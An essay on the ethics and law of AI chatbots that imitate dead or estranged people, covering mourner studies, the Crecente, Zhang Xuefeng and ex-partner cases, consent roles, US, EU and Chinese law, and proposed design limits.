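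People in the Boulder study found comfort in simulations that got facts wrong. If comfort is worth more than accuracy, this counts against the sixth step of Ward's argument. But the study supports the fourth step. Participants reacted sharply to a wrong endearment but let wrong facts pass, which suggests people are most likely to accept an invention when it sounds right.

A simulation can comfort users who don't believe what it invents. One of Li and Lan's participants felt guilty because she had once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She told the simulated grandmother, felt forgiven, and said, "I know it is not real." The conversation comforted her without making her believe anything false about her past. The scarf story is different because S17 wanted to know whether it had happened. Ward's argument is therefore strongest when users mistake invented events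 and opinions for real ones. Ward also says that the risk depends on design, so a company could reduce it while still offering some kinds of comfort.

### Three people who did not agree

Jennifer Crecente was 18 when a former boyfriend murdered her in 2006. Dakota Digital Academy's *ghostbots harmful or a new afterlife* recounts that eighteen years later, her father received an alert about a new online profile with her name and picture. Someone had made a chatbot of her on Character.AI, where users create characters for others to talk to. After a public outcry, the company acknowledged that the bot broke its rules, according to van Kempen and colleagues. A name and a photograph were enough to start the bot, so controls on her private records would not have prevented it.

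Zhang Xuefeng was known in China for blunt advice about which university courses lead to jobs. After his death, his public work was used to make a package that lets an AI agent advise people in his manner. The package is much like the ones COLLEAGUE.SKILL makes from former employees' records. This is the easiest of the three cases to defend, because he gave the advice for strangers to use. But he did not agree to give new advice after his death. The job market will change, and a student may choose a course because of a recommendation Zhang never made. The package could avoid this by quoting his published views with their dates and leaving his name off anything new.

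The person being imitated may still be alive. Suppose Maya and Tom separate, and he pastes years of her messages into a chatbot and tells it to imitate her. *Non-death loss and GenAI* (2026) calls such simulations "griefbots of the living". Tom received the messages lawfully and can reread them, but the simulation would also give him new ones, including affection she has chosen to stop giving. He could use it to rehearse an argument about custody or to guess where she might go. Unlike the dead, Maya can answer if he asks for permission, and if he avoids asking because she would refuse, he already knows he shouldn't create the simulation.

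| | Jennifer Crecente | Zhang Xuefeng | Maya, as a former partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person imitated | Her name and face served a stranger's purposes | He gets credit or blame for advice he never gave | She loses control over ending the relationship |
| The user | Gains little that an invented character couldn't offer | Gets guidance in a familiar style | May feel comforted, or may find it harder to move on |
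| Other people | Her father had to discover it and complain | Students may rely on outdated advice | Children or a new partner may appear in the messages |

*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) distinguishes three roles: the data donor, whom the simulation imitates; the data recipient, who holds the donor's data after the donor dies; and the service interactant, who talks to the simulation. Companies often treat a paying relative as if she could decide for all three.

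In one invented scenario, a woman builds a simulation of her grandmother. When the free premium trial ends, the simulation starts recommending food delivery services in the grandmother's voice. The woman wants to switch it off respectfully, but the company has no way to do that. In another, an old man consents to a simulation of himself and secretly buys a 20-year subscription to it for his adult children, who have not consented. One of them ignores it and gets a stream of emails in their father's voice.

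Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want companies to consider the consent of both the person imitated and those who will talk to the simulation. They suggest asking relatives who want to build a simulation whether they ever talked with the dead person about how that person wanted to be remembered. They also propose age limits, clear warnings that the user is talking to an AI, and a dignified way to retire a simulation, which the University of Cambridge says might include a ceremony.

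### What the law covers

In the United States, legal protection varies by state and mostly covers voices, faces and commercial use. California requires the rights holder's consent to use a dead person's digital replica in a film or sound recording, but only if that person's identity had commercial value at death. Tennessee protects everyone's voice and likeness for at least ten years after death, mainly against advertising and public distribution. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in 2025, would create a federal right over digital replicas. These kinds of laws might have helped Zhang's heirs if he had been American, but they would probably not stop Tom from using a private, text-only simulation of Maya.

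In the European Union, the GDPR leaves the protection of dead people's data to national law. The AI Act requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Its definition of a deepfake refers to content resembling "existing persons", which van Kempen and colleagues argue excludes the dead. Courts might interpret the phrase more broadly, but the definition covers only images, audio and video, so a text chatbot would still fall outside it. A living former partner is better protected, because the company running the simulation would need a legal basis under the GDPR to use Maya's data.

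China gives relatives the clearest rights. Under its Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue someone who violates the person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy. Its data protection law also lets close relatives copy or delete the person's data for their own legitimate purposes, unless the person arranged otherwise. Companies that offer face or voice editing must tell users to get separate consent from the person whose face or voice is edited. China's internet regulator has also drafted rules for "digital humans" that would require consent and visible labels. But the right to sue doesn't settle disputes between relatives, such as when Maya's mother wants the simulation deleted and Tom wants to keep it.

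### Should an assistant ever speak as its former user?

An assistant should not speak as its former user by default, and relatives should not be able to give permission on her behalf. Maya asked the assistant for help with a mortgage or a sore throat, and nothing about that suggests she wanted to be imitated after her death. Van Kempen and colleagues cite a survey of 2,749 people in Japan in which many wanted their data deleted and only about 20% would allow commercial use of it, even if they were paid during their lifetime. The survey doesn't measure what people would allow their own families to do, but it is a reason not to treat silence as agreement.

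Maya's six entries also show how little Tom would gain from a simulation built on them.

| Entry | What the simulation might do | A better source for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy | Mention it, perhaps wrongly | Her medical records |
| Her mother's diagnosis | Reveal it to him | Her mother, if she wants to tell him |
| Client's price list | Disclose confidential prices | None, since he has no claim to it |
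| Joint mortgage | Invent a balance | The lender |
| Unhappy in her marriage | Present a guess as her own confession | None that could settle it |
| Prefers short answers | Make her sound abrupt | Her messages to him |

A person who wants to leave a simulation of herself should build it from material she chose for it, such as recorded stories, letters and selected chats. The provider should exclude anything the system inferred about her and anything other people would reasonably expect her to keep private. She should give permission for the simulation separately from any permission to read her chats, and specify who may talk to it, whether it may use her voice and whether it may answer new questions. This permission belongs in the account settings with her other instructions for after her death, and she should be able to withdraw it.

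The people in both studies already knew the simulation was an AI, so a banner saying "This is an AI" is not enough. A stricter rule would let the simulation say "I" only when it quotes her, and would require a link from each quotation to the original. The simulation could describe her in the third person, but would have to say when it was guessing. If Tom asked what she would think of his new job, it might answer, "She never wrote about this. In 2025 she told you, 'Take the one that gets you home by six.'" That would remove much of Ward's boundary problem, since Tom could see which words were hers.

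Some mourners would find this version cold. One Boulder participant said it was uncomfortable to meet a stranger who claimed to represent his grandfather. An adult could instead choose a version that makes up replies in the first person and marks each one as invented, if the person imitated had expressly allowed it. Companies should first test whether the marks help mourners remember what the person really said. They could give each mourner one of the two versions for a month, check its factual claims with another relative, and later ask the mourner which claims came from the dead person. The study should also measure grief, because marks that keep memories accurate may not be worth using if they make people feel much worse.

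Children should not use either version alone. Jack Manning, who led the Boulder study, lost his sister when they were both children. He told the university that he found it "very scary" to imagine himself at 11, talking unsupervised at night to a chatbot that answered as her.

The simulation also needs an end date. *Can chatbots preserve our relationships with the dead* reports that the website of one company, You, Only Virtual, promises that "you never have to say goodbye". A year is a reasonable first term, and the user could renew it within any limit the dead person set. The simulation should never contact anyone first, carry advertisements or plead for more time. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) examines the risks of such systems, including a "second death" when a simulation disappears. A known end date gives the user time to prepare for this loss. She should keep the original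 letters and recordings afterwards, as customers of a memorial service should when it closes.

Relatives need a limited veto. Any of them should be able to refuse contact with the simulation and have private information about themselves removed from it. Close relatives should also be able to stop it from going public, unless the dead person clearly wanted that. But if Maya had chosen to leave a private simulation for Tom, an estranged brother shouldn't be able to take it away because he dislikes the idea. Her mother could still insist that it never mention the diagnosis.

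Tom could still open a general-purpose chatbot and describe Maya from memory, as most of Li and Lan's participants did with their relatives. After her death, this is much easier to accept because the recollections are his own and he knows what he put in. The provider should still tell him that any story he doesn't recognise may be invented, and it should not use her account to fill gaps in what he remembers.
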